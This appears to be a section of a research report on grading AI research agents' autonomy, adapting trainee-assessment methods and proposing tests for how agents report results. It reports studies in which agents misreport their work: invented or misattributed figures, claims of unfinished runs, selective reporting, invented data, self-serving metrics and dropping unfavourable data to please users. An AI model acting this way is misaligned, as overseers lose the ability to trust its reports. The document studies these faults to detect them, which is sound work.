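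Ten Cate and colleagues separate decisions made on the spot from formal ones. An on-the-spot decision, such as letting a trainee do a task on a busy night, applies only to that occasion. A formal decision gives the trainee lasting permission to work at a stated level of supervision, and should rest on many observations, preferably in different settings. They also warn that first impressions can bias everything a supervisor notices later.

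### How well the ratings agree

Researchers test such ratings by working out how much of their variation comes from the trainees and how much from everything else. *Direct observation of procedural skills (DOPS) assessment in diagnostic gastroscopy* (2019) did this for trainees learning to examine the stomach with a camera. The trainees' ability accounted for only 31% of the variation. Differences between cases accounted for 43%, the assessors' subjectivity for 18%, and the strictness of some assessors for 8%.

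Averaging several ratings helps, but it matters who gives them. If *a* assessors each watch *c* cases, these percentages imply that the reliability of a trainee's average rating is

31 / (31 + 26/*a* + 43/(*a* × *c*)),

where 26 is the sum of the two percentages for assessors. Reliability here is the share of the variation in average ratings that reflects real differences between trainees. Three assessors who watch three cases each reach 0.70, the minimum that the study required. A single assessor can't get past about 0.54, however many cases they watch, because more cases do nothing about that assessor's own biases. Only 12% of the trainees had enough ratings from enough people to meet the minimum.

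Ratings are also more reliable when they cover a variety of tasks. *There is no "too small" for frequent workplace-based assessment* (2024) analysed entrustment ratings of 20 trainees in anaesthesia. Differences between the trainees accounted for 21% of the variation in ratings. The study estimated that 12 ratings by four supervisors would have a reliability of 0.7 if they covered three activities and 0.8 if they covered six, but these figures are extrapolated from a small group. *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency* (2026) states that there is limited evidence on how many observations and raters a dependable decision needs.

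Collecting more ratings helps little if everyone scores near the top. In *Teaching and assessing intra-operative consultations in competency-based medical education* (2021), trainee pathologists averaged 4.72 out of 5, and differences between them accounted for 5% of the variation. The same form asked whether the trainee was ready to do the procedure safely alone, and supervisors answered no in 17 of 73 cases. They were apparently more willing to express doubts when asked directly than on a five-point scale.

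Trainees don't always agree with their supervisors about their own performance either. *Trainee anaesthetist self-assessment using an entrustment scale in workplace-based assessment* (2024) compared trainees' self-ratings with their supervisors' ratings on a nine-point scale. The ratings were identical 32% of the time and within one point of each other 66% of the time. Trainees rated themselves lower on average, at 6.1 against 6.8. The supervisors' ratings clustered near the top of the scale, so it is hard to say who was right.

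### Separateness: the bibliometric indicator

A committee that has never watched an applicant work can't use a supervision scale. It has to judge independence from a list of publications, most of them co-authored. The European Research Council, which funds research across Europe, has treated at least one publication without the doctoral supervisor as a sign of independence. Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2019), in *Measuring researcher independence using bibliometric data*, point out that this is easy to game, because a supervisor who knows the rule can stay off a paper. They also cite research in which evaluators often considered women dependent on their supervisors but men independent, even when the men had followed their supervisors' line of research.

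Their alternative combines four measures, which they calculate from publication records:

- *I*₁ is the supervisor's centrality in the researcher's network of co-authors. It is high if the supervisor has links to the best-connected people in the network.
- *I*₂ is the supervisor's clustering in that network. It is high if the supervisor belongs to one tight group, which suggests that the researcher has other collaborators outside it.
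- *I*₃ is the share of the researcher's papers that the supervisor did not co-author.
- *I*₄ is the share of the researcher's topics in which the supervisor has not been active.

To find the topics, van den Besselaar and Sandström look at which papers cite the same earlier work. Two papers with *S*₁ and *S*₂ references, *F* of them in common, have a similarity of *F*/√(*S*₁*S*₂). An algorithm then groups similar papers into topics. The overall score is

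((1 − *I*₁) + *I*₂ + *I*₃ + 2*I*₄) / 4.

They tried it on two pairs of researchers. Each pair shared a specialty, and university managers had considered all four researchers very promising.

| Researcher | *I*₁ | *I*₂ | *I*₃ | *I*₄ | Score | Later career |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.76 | Full professor |
| B | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.13 | Industry |
| C | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.89 | Full professor |
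| D | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.33 | Industry |

A and C became professors, as their higher independence scores predicted, even though B and D had more citations. But the study covered only four people, and leaving for industry doesn't prove that someone lacks independence. Van den Besselaar and Sandström call the study a proof of concept and want a test on a large sample.

The formula is also provisional. It counts *I*₄ twice because *I*₄ ranged only from 0 to 0.5 in the sample, but *I*₄ is defined to go up to 1, which would allow a total of 1.25.

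A quarter of Researcher D's papers had no supervisor as a coauthor, which would satisfy the simple rule, but all of those papers were on the supervisors' topics. D's two supervisors had never published together, so D might have been doing original work that connected their fields. Van den Besselaar and Sandström checked the dates and found that the supervisors had been working on both topics for years before D arrived. The topics therefore came from the supervisors, but the idea of connecting them could still have been D's.

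The indicator doesn't suit fields in which everyone is listed as an author on every paper or most people publish alone. It can also wrongly classify a former student as a follower when their supervisor moves into the student's new topic, unless someone checks who published on it first.

### How a supervisor's help disappears

| Scale | What it grades | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Research Skill Development framework | How much the student decides, and how much guidance comes with the task | Whether the student could have managed with less guidance |
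| Entrustment | How much supervision the trainee needs on a named task | Help that the supervisor gives out of sight, and how far the level reflects the supervisor's own caution |
| Bibliometric indicator | How separate the researcher's co-authors and topics are from the supervisor's | Who had the ideas, and whether they were any good |

None of these scales directly records who made each decision in a piece of work, so a trainee can look independent even with a great deal of help from a supervisor. In *Bridging the gap*, a study of how hospitals supervise first-year doctors, supervisors described letting the juniors see patients unaccompanied, but only after telling them what to ask and consider. "I often plant a seed in their head before they go in," one said. Someone who saw only the visit would think the doctor was working alone. The study treats this as a separate level of supervision,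 but it could do so only because the supervisors mentioned the briefing.

Similar help can inflate the other grades. One of the business students praised a teacher who asked for a "roadmap" of each assignment weeks before it was due, so that the teacher could give directions. Willison and colleagues counted this as the fourth degree because the student had proposed the plan. If the teacher rewrote most of a plan like this, the finished assignment could still look like the student's own project. A professor can also give a former student a promising new topic, suggest the experiments, and not be listed as an author on the papers. Each such topic and paper would raise the student's score.

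These scales can also grade someone too low. Karen, the chemist in Gardner's interviews whose supervisor overruled her, would probably get a low grade on any of them, however good her ideas were.

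## Choosing a scale and defining its levels

Scales of autonomy for AI systems are not interchangeable, even though they usually run from 0 or 1 up to 4 or 5. One system from 2024 gets a 4 on one scale and a 2 on another, and each rating is reasonable under its scale's definitions.

### Same numbers, different measurements

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Epoch AI, 2026) breaks AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI systems automate. Feng and colleagues instead name five roles that an agent's user can play. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) defines six levels for machines that do science. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a different set of six levels to compare 24 working research systems.

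| Level | Epoch AI: what the AI does in a task | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | King: what the system covers | Ding and colleagues: what the system covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | (no such level) | Only the calculations or searches that people request | Gives assistance |
| 1 | Marginal: occasional lookups or polishing | Operator: plans and drives the work | One bounded task | Searches and codes while a person drives |
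| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts, while a human "mostly drives and reviews everything" | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work | Several linked tasks, with repeated human intervention | One stage of research, alone |
| 3 | Collaborates: does "large chunks under close human direction" | Consultant: gives advice when the agent asks | Chooses and runs experiments within a set question | A chain of stages, from idea to report |
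| 4 | Leads: does most of the task from "a high-level ask"; a human supervises, corrects and approves | Approver: signs off important actions and removes obstacles | Forms its own smaller questions within a broad field | Feeds its results back into the next step |
| 5 | Autonomous: end to end, with "little or no human involvement" | Observer: can watch or switch the agent off | Finds important problems and runs whole programmes | Open-ended research, which no system in the survey does |

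Epoch AI's scale measures the share of a task that the AI does. An agent that restarts crashed training runs and an agent that decides which experiments to scale up could both get a 4, although the second job needs far more judgement, so a rating means little unless the task is named. Epoch AI split tasks that need "taste" especially finely because people disagree about them, and it calls its ratings "quite subjective".

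The five user roles describe how people and the agent work together, whatever the quality of the result. King says that his levels describe human intervention, but a system reaches higher levels mostly by covering more stages of research. He also wants autonomy reported separately from capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk. He points out that important discoveries can come from a system at level 3, and that one at level 5 can turn out work that is trivial or wrong.

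Ding and colleagues also count stages up to level 3, but at level 4 they look at the quality of checking. In a mechanical loop, the system uses its own score to choose its next step, such as keeping a changed setting when the score rises. In a validated loop, an outside check such as a physical measurement determines whether the system revises its hypothesis. Of the nine systems that reached level 4, seven had mechanical loops and one had a loop that its developers asserted without evidence. Only CAMEO, a 2020 platform for materials research that predates agents built on language models, had a validated loop. ChatBattery came close, but its laboratory work only confirms a final candidate and does not guide the search.

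This distinction matters a lot in alignment research because many experiments rely on a grader model, an AI model that scores the work of another AI model. An agent that adjusts a training method until the grader model detects less deception is running a mechanical loop, even if that loop covers many stages of research.

The AI Scientist, which goes from ideas to finished machine-learning papers, has two ratings. Ding and colleagues put it at level 4 because its results feed into its next steps. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey with a scale from 0 to 4, puts it at level 2 because people still have to judge whether its results are valid. Two readers can also give different ratings on the same scale. A second reader rated ten of the systems in Ding and colleagues' survey and chose the same autonomy level as the first reader only half the time. The second reader saw only abstracts, which probably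 explains some of the disagreement.

Job titles, like level numbers, can mean different things on different scales. In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) call the AI a consultant at level 1, where it answers questions in a chat window. Feng and colleagues instead call the human a consultant at level 3, where the agent does most of the work.

### Autonomy as a choice and as an achievement

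These scales also disagree about whether developers choose an agent's autonomy or the agent earns it.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose how autonomous an agent is. They imagine one agent, with the same tools and the same request to explain the economic impact of generative AI, at all five levels. At level 1, the user plans the work while the agent suggests searches and summarises articles. At level 5, the agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only read its activity log or press an emergency off switch. The agent is equally capable in both cases. Treating autonomy as a choice lets a developer restrict even a very capable agent wherever mistakes would be serious.

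*AutoResearch AI* treats autonomy as an achievement. To reach level 3 on the paper's scale, a system must produce scientifically credible results without routine human checking, and a longer pipeline doesn't count. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, likewise describe autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance. If autonomy were only a choice made by the laboratory, it could raise an agent's level just by switching off the approval prompts.

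*Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026), keeps both ideas by using two five-level scales, one for what an agent can do and one for what the company allows it to do. Capability sets the highest level of permission possible, and the company chooses a level within that limit at which the risk is acceptable. Organisations already treat employees this way, since someone who is able to do a task may still need approval for it. The capability scale is less suited to grading research because it lists functions, such as planning several steps or coordinating tools, and not how well the agent performs them, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that plans a project well from one that plans it badly.

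Feng and colleagues' proposal for measuring autonomy comes closer to what a grader needs. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it misses the pass mark, it tries again with a user who can approve or reject its actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on. Its level depends on the least help it needs to pass. Suppose the pass mark is 80%, and the agent scores 60% alone, 65% with approvals and 85% with advice. It gets level 3, with the user as consultant. Although Feng and colleagues present autonomy as a choice, this procedure measures what the agent can achieve. It needs a pass mark, which is easy to set for code but very hard for choosing between research directions.

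A grade for research autonomy should record what an agent has achieved, not what it is permitted to do, which is a separate decision. But an agent that must always ask for approval can never show what it would have decided on its own, so a laboratory should sometimes let an ungraded agent make its own decisions where mistakes do no harm, for instance on a copy of a finished project.

### Five levels for alignment research

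The five levels below combine three existing ideas. The scales for students grade decisions, medical training and Epoch AI grade one kind of task at a time, and Ding and colleagues require outside checking. Nobody has tested whether two graders using these levels would agree.

| Level | Decision handed over | Minimum evidence | Disqualifying failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reporting | What to include in the account of a specified experiment | Someone checks several reports against the raw data, including a report on a failed run, and finds nothing important missing or wrong | The agent invents a result, or hides one or a departure from the instructions |
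| 2. Interpreting | What the results do and do not show | The agent finds the main rival explanation in several sets of results with known flaws, and doesn't invent flaws in sound ones | The agent states a conclusion that its own figures contradict or leave open |
| 3. Choosing the next experiment | What to do next within someone else's question | Experienced researchers, who don't know who made each choice or how it turned out, find the agent's choices acceptable | The agent keeps choosing experiments whose results could not change the answer |
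| 4. Running a project | How to pursue a broad goal, what to drop and when to stop | The agent completes several projects, including one that it should abandon; the logs show that it made the main decisions, and an outside check supports its conclusions | The agent changes the goal or the measure of success so that it can report a success |
| 5. Proposing directions | Which questions to recommend across several projects | Experts compare its dated, reasoned proposals with people's proposals without knowing which are which, and somebody follows up what happened | The agent recommends a direction while ignoring evidence, already in the projects' records, that undermines it |

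The word "several" is vague because no study has shown how many cases are enough. The disqualifying failures are strict because an agent that hides one bad result in fifty has a good average, but its supervisor can no longer rely on any report without checking it.

Level 5 includes proposing what to do, but no level on this scale includes authorization. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direction-setting, which means deciding what to investigate and which experiments to run, from authorization, which means approving decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong, such as starting a costly training run or weakening the oversight of agents. Even excellent judgment about which questions to study would not justify letting an agent approve its own computing budget.

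### The example experiment at each level

In the example experiment, deceptive answers fell from 124 to 48 out of 400 after training, while refusals rose from 16 to 88. Suppose a grader model labelled the responses and nobody has compared its labels with a person's.

At level 1, the agent gives all four figures. It adds that it ran each prompt once, that a grader model assigned the labels, and that it reran six prompts because the first responses came back empty. Reporting only the fall in deceptive answers would be a serious failure, even though that figure is correct.

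An agent working at level 2 notices that deceptive answers fell by 76 and refusals rose by 72. Nearly all of the improvement could come from the model refusing prompts that it used to answer deceptively. The agent might write, "The model gives fewer deceptive answers, but these results do not show that it has become more honest." It also calculates that the deceptive share of answers, excluding refusals, fell from 32% to 15%. It warns that this drop does not show greater honesty either, because the model may have refused the prompts that were most likely to produce deception. The grader model may also be missing deception in the new answers.

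At level 3 the agent has to choose what to do about this. It could write more prompts, train a second model, or compare the responses to each prompt before and after training. It chooses the comparison because the data already exist and the two explanations predict different results. If the model learned to refuse, most of the prompts it now refuses should be ones it used to answer deceptively. If it became more honest, many of the prompts that used to get deceptive answers should now get honest ones.

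The level 4 agent starts with only a broad goal, to find out whether the training method makes models more honest. It plans the comparison itself and finds that 70 of the 88 prompts the trained model refuses used to get deceptive answers. Of the other 54 prompts that used to get deceptive answers, 45 still do, so the method has mostly taught the model to refuse. The agent revises its plan, writes down what result would make it give up, and tries the method once more with a penalty for needless refusals. When the model does no better, the agent stops and reports that the method failed, rather than looking for another measure on which the method seems to work.

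An agent at level 5 also reads the records of the team's other projects. One measures flattery and another compares two ways of catching lies, and both rely on the same unchecked grader model. The agent recommends that two people label a few hundred responses before any of the three projects continues, because an error in the grader model could invalidate all of them. It says which project it would delay to make time for the labeling, and how accurate the grader model would have to be to keep the original order of work. None of the projects looks especially bad by itself, so an agent that ranked them only by their promised results would probably miss the problem.

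### Passing a high level and failing a low one

An AI agent at level 4 may be unable to do some of the work at levels 1 to 3. For people, it is a fair guess that someone at level 4 can do all of it, since Feldon and colleagues found that research skills largely rise and fall together. But King describes self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. Such a laboratory can search efficiently for a better catalyst without ever forming or testing an explicit hypothesis, so it does something like level 3 without level 2. A language model could propose a sensible research direction from its reading and then misreport the first experiment.

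A laboratory should usually grant a grade only to an agent that also meets every lower level, even though an agent can meet a higher level without meeting the lower ones. A person who hands over a whole project no longer sees each result, so weaknesses at the lower levels go uncorrected. Suppose an agent does each of three tasks (reporting, interpreting and choosing) acceptably 90% of the time, and that its errors are independent. It gets all three right in 73% of steps (0.9³), but gets ten consecutive steps right only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so this estimate is too pessimistic, but small weaknesses do add up over a long project.

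For levels 1 to 4, a sensible rule is to grade an agent at the highest level it passes together with every level below it. Level 5 is an exception, because an agent could compare projects well without being able to run an experiment, just as a good research director may not have run one for years. But the agent has to understand the results it compares, so it should pass at least levels 1 and 2 in each area concerned. People can still read proposals from an agent that has passed no levels, as long as they treat them as suggestions.

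### A profile for each type of task

The best illustration of uneven autonomy is *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026), a report on training a small open language model with agents' help. Nine of the main contributors each rated the agents' autonomy on 11 types of task. At level 2 of their scale, the AI carries out workflows that people have specified. At level 3, it adapts routine workflows but needs approval for important decisions. At level 4, it works independently towards goals that people set, and at level 5 it also finds the goals.

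| Level assigned | Types of task |
|---|---|
| 4 | Experimentation and monitoring; deployment |
| 3 | Data cleaning; data acquisition; synthetic data; low-level operators; training and inference frameworks; computing resources; model evaluation |
| 2 | Model architecture; learning algorithms |

The 99 ratings average about 3.1, although averaging such levels is dubious because the steps between them may not be equal. A manager who read this average as "level 3" would trust the agents too much with learning algorithms and too little with monitoring. The ZGCM team concludes that it is better to describe autonomy task by task than to assign a single level to the whole workflow.

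The ratings are the contributors' opinions of their own project, and they sometimes differ widely. For model evaluation, seven contributors chose level 4, one chose level 3 and one chose level 1, and the team settled on level 3. The person who chose level 1 may have had harder evaluations to do, or may have used the agents differently. A profile shows where contributors disagree, though it doesn't resolve the disagreement. The contrast between monitoring and architecture is more convincing, because no contributor rated either of the two design tasks above level 3.

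Company-wide figures can hide even more. Anthropic has published the share of its work at different levels of Epoch AI's rubric. Pistillo and colleagues point out that such shares can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task. If agents lead a quarter of a company's work, they might lead a quarter of each project or all the work on one project in four. In the second case, there may be a project that no person has followed closely.

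Here is a hypothetical profile for one agent:

| Type of task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for deception with prompts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 3 |
| Retraining a model with a known method | Pass | Fail | Pass | Not tested | 1 |
| Studying a model's internal workings | Fail | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | None |

The second row is the most useful because it shows that the agent chooses its next training runs well but misreads their results, so a person should interpret each run before the agent continues. A single number for the agent, or even the final column alone, would not show this.

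A profile with narrower task types is more accurate but takes more work, because each row needs its own evidence. Epoch AI split a task in two whenever AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. A laboratory could similarly split a row when the agent consistently succeeds at one part and fails at another. Zimmer and colleagues note that a researcher may use different levels for different tasks within one project, so the rows should describe kinds of work rather than whole projects.

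### Where the comparison with trainees fails

The studies of students and doctors suggest what to look for, but an AI agent differs from a trainee in ways that change how to interpret the evidence.

An agent's skills can be uneven in ways that would surprise a supervisor who saw them in a student. For *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked researchers, from undergraduate interns to senior doctoral students, to write tasks that are easy for people but likely to be hard for agents. The best combination of model and software completed 56 of the 82 tasks. It succeeded on 10 of 13 tasks that called for independent judgement, such as recognising a dead end or disagreeing with an instruction, but on only 8 of 14 hands-on tasks, such as coding and setting up experiments. This result is mainly a reason not to infer one skill from another. Each category had few tasks, and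 Claude Opus 4.7, the model in that combination, is no longer among the strongest. The tasks were also chosen to be difficult for agents, so the overall score is a poor guide to performance on ordinary research.

A laboratory can also run many copies of an agent. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents working at once in August 2026. Copies make testing much easier, because a grader can give fifty of them the same task and count how many make the same mistake, which a hospital cannot do with a trainee. But a flaw in the model can turn up in thousands of projects at once. Copies that review each other's work may also share the same blind spots, whereas three assessors of a trainee doctor have different biases that partly cancel out.

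A student who fabricates results may lose a degree and a reputation, which is a reason to be careful, and a supervisor relies on this without thinking much about it. An agent has no lasting career to lose, and it may not remember last month's criticism unless someone has saved it. The ZGCM team keeps validated scripts, checklists and debugging history in a store that all its agents can use. When one of these agents stops repeating a mistake, the improvement may come from the store rather than the model, and it could disappear if someone moves the model elsewhere.

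Finally, a leading AI company replaces its models every few months. Feldon and colleagues could follow the same students for four years, but an agent may change before it finishes two projects. The software around the model matters too. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 56, 53 or 51 of Wang and colleagues' tasks, depending on which of three agent programs ran it. The difference could be chance, but it is a good reason to grade the whole combination of model, software and tools. A laboratory can repeat the tests for levels 1 and 2 within days of an upgrade, but the evidence for levels 4 and 5 can take months to collect, and the laboratory may have retired the model by then. The old grade is then only a guess about the new model, and the laboratory should start by testing whether the new model still reports its results accurately.

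## Grading how an agent reports and interprets results

Level 1 is the easiest to check because a research agent leaves its code, data and logs. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) points out that even a careful laboratory notebook captures only part of the reasoning behind a person's project, whereas an agent's log keeps every command it runs and every result it reads. Level 2 is harder to check because no log contains the correct interpretation of a result. A grader can get around this by giving the agent results with a flaw the grader knows about.

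### Checking a report in four steps

The later checks take more work, but they catch errors that the earlier ones miss:

1. Rerun the experiment from the agent's code and see whether the same figures come out.
2. Trace the reported figures to the runs and measurements that produced them.
3. Count the runs in the logs and compare them with the plan and the report.
4. Look for changes to the data or the metric that the agent didn't disclose.

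A rerun won't match the original result exactly if a model's responses vary by chance. The example experiment found 48 deceptive answers after training. A rerun that finds 45 or 52 is no cause for concern, but one that finds 90 is.

A rerun also repeats any bug in the code. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes an agent that had to predict which of two chatbots would win a comparison, or whether they would tie. Its code stored the outcomes as words but configured the scoring function for numbers. The function returned an error of exactly 0.0, a perfect score, whatever the model predicted, and the system treated this solution as its best. Rerunning the code would give 0.0 again, but a grader could catch the bug by feeding the scoring code deliberately bad predictions and checking whether the score gets worse.

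### Reproducing published work

Agents can now do much of the rerunning themselves. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents can reproduce published research. In the hardest version, the agent gets a paper's code, data and README file, and has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Better software around the model contributed a lot to this improvement. On its *CORE-Bench Hard* page, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard declares the benchmark solved and reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better in Claude Code than in the benchmark's own agent program, especially after a few corrections to the grading.

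Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, then read the agents' logs to see whether the high scores were genuine. They found errors in 15 tasks, and 20 tasks where the agent could take a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a results file that came with the code. After they corrected the benchmark, the best agent still completed all 39 tasks and several others missed only one. The top agents did about as well on 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, so the saturation seems to be real.

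But CORE-Bench is a narrow test. It only includes papers whose code somebody had already managed to run. In *ClaroAI-Bench*, which uses real biomedical papers, an agent with a full set of tools reproduced 20 of 33. CORE-Bench also doesn't test whether an agent can rebuild an analysis from a description of the methods. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested this with social science papers, giving agents the data but none of the original code.

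The biggest gap for grading is that the agent reports on somebody else's experiment. It has no failed runs of its own to omit and no disappointing result to explain, so it could score 100% on CORE-Bench and still fail level 1. Nadgir and colleagues also found that agents were bad at judging their own success. Five agents succeeded 93% of the time on average but gave an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A grader therefore can't use an agent's stated confidence to decide which reports to check.

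### Tracing figures to their source

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents reported their own work accurately. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to American national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every follow-up, with no time limit. A grader model then compared the 135 papers with the code and logs, and 114 failed its integrity check. Many had more than one fault: 90 papers didn't match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed.

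The check was strict, since one fault was enough to fail a paper.

| Agent | Papers with no integrity fault | Papers that met at least 90% of the integrity conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Six other agents | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

Strictness therefore explains only a small part of the failures. A bigger worry is that the grader, GPT-6 Astra, was also the best-scoring agent. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Claude passed 12, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 6, but it also rated the papers by OpenAI's agents as the cleanest. The ranking of the companies may be fairly reliable, but the share of papers that fail depends a lot on which model grades them.

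To check whether the agents had made up their numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of the 53 results that lacked support, 47 appeared in the agent's files but measured something else. One agent reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but the figure came from the baseline that the method was supposed to beat. Another reported an overhead of 1.57, but the only match was a log entry for how many seconds a step took.

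Automatically searching the files for each reported number is therefore nearly useless as a check. It accepted 87–95% of the unsupported results. In the example experiment, a search for the 12% deception rate might well find 0.12 as the rate for a different model or as the value of a setting.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that does better. To check a number in a paper, it looks for matching numbers in the result files and scores each match by how many words its label shares with the paper's sentence or table cell. It then repeats the search with slightly wrong numbers, and certifies the original number only if it scores higher than all of them. For example, one agent reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749. The program found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits" and found no match as good for alternatives such as 0.8747 and 0.8751, so it certified the figure.

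People agreed with 78 of the 85 results that the program certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the others were fine too, so a missing certificate is a reason to check the result, not evidence of misconduct. A language model given the same evidence accepted nearly all of the supported results, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The two work best together. In a separate sample, people confirmed 51 of the 52 results that both had accepted.

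A grader should also check some figures from the middle of a report. Claude Opus 5.5 did well with the original grader model, which checked only two or three points about the source of numbers in each paper. But the program certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers, compared with 76% of GPT-6 Astra's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 reports its headline figures correctly and is less careful with the rest, although they haven't tested this.

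### Missing runs and undisclosed changes

An agent can mislead readers with a correct figure if it reports only the best of many results. Suppose it tests 20 versions of a training method, none of which works, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work by luck. If the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one version will appear to work.

The remedy is to count the tests the agent ran and adjust for that number. In *CONFIRM*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system that determines which brain-imaging findings an agent may report. The system uses the largest of three counts: the tests the agent declared, the tests in its history, and the measurements it fitted. The simplest adjustment divides the 5% significance threshold by this count, so with 20 tests a result would have to meet a threshold of 0.25%.

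The grader should check the number of completed runs against the original plan as well as the logs. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then built a completion check from the script's list, so the check showed "41/41" runs complete although four planned runs had never started. The agent kept relying on this check in later reviews. A dated plan would have exposed the gap, but 128 of the 135 papers came without adequate files, such as a plan written before the runs or a record of what the agent had tried.

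In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) designed tests for four faults in AI-run research. They asked two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. Because the task was invented, neither system could have seen it in training.

| Possible fault | Test | Result |
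|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Offer 20 datasets of known difficulty, with or without the best earlier score on each | The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group 47% of the time with the scores and 18% without them. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list. |
| Training on test data | Mislabel 20% or 30% of the test cases, so that honest accuracy can't get far above 80% or 70% | Neither system did this, but in 7 of 40 runs they used only part of the data or invented new data. |
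| Misusing metrics | Offer two equally good metrics and make one of them look worse | Neither system favoured the flattering metric. Agent Laboratory followed the order of the list, and The AI Scientist v2 used neither metric in 16 of 40 runs. |
| Selective reporting | Reverse the test scores of five experiments, so that the best in training has the worst test score | The AI Scientist v2 chose the best-trained experiment 32% of the time instead of 82%. For Agent Laboratory, the share fell from 79% to 44%. |

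The last result is the most worrying, because test scores used to choose between experiments are no longer a fair test of them. The systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the tests are still useful. For example, the test with mislabelled cases showed that The AI Scientist v2 must have changed the data in three runs, because it reported 100% accuracy, which should have been impossible. The same test missed a run in which Agent Laboratory invented a dataset, because its score of 66% was below the 70% limit. Luo and colleagues found the invented dataset only by reading the code.

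They also measured how much the logs help a language model find these faults, using 800 cases, half of which had one. With the paper alone, the model was right 51% of the time, no better than chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, but it still flagged 30% of the sound cases as faulty. Outside evaluators often can't get the logs. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of the research systems in their survey had public code, but only 38% had the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

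### How far to trust an agent's account

Some misreporting happens because agents rely on each other's summaries. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried four times to have a chain of AI agents produce a machine-learning paper, and three attempts failed. The fourth, a study of how to detect attempts to get round a model's safety training, was accepted at a conference for papers with AI authors. The agents repeatedly announced success when the results had plainly failed. Trehan and Chopra traced this to the evaluating agent, which read report files from the previous stage instead of the raw logs. Even in the successful project, some degenerate output went unnoticed until a person stepped in. They didn't count how often each problem occurred, and their models are now old, but the advice to evaluate from raw output seems sound for any model.

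Some evidence also favours the agents. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports on two projects whose reviewers read all the code and every call to the model. The reviewers found no hidden or misreported experiments, and the agents dropped marketable claims in favour of negative results. Seven of 11 respondents had expected the agents to cherry-pick results or search for significant ones. This is encouraging, but an agent that misreports one project in three would still report both projects accurately 44% of the time.

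What the user wants may also affect how an agent reports and interprets results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helped staff compare versions of a product. Some staff wanted positive results and asked, for instance, whether there was any valid reason to remove a particular date from the data. In several sessions, the agent suggested removing the unfavourable days. Level 1 tests should therefore include some tasks in which the user clearly wants a particular answer.

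A grader can't tell from a log whether an agent lied. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) explains that execution records establish what happened but not necessarily what the agent judged to be true when it wrote its report. The grader can still withhold level 1, because a false report misleads its reader whether or not the agent lied. The distinction matters more afterwards, when the laboratory has to decide whether better record-keeping would fix the problem.

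### Planted-flaw tests

A planted-flaw test for level 2 starts with a sound set of results. The grader introduces one flaw, such as a confound (something else that changed along with the treatment and could explain the result), and asks the agent for an ordinary report. It is important not to ask the agent to look for flaws, because that gives away half the answer. The grader then scores three things:

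- whether the agent finds the confound
- whether it works out how much of the result the confound could explain
- whether it limits its claim accordingly

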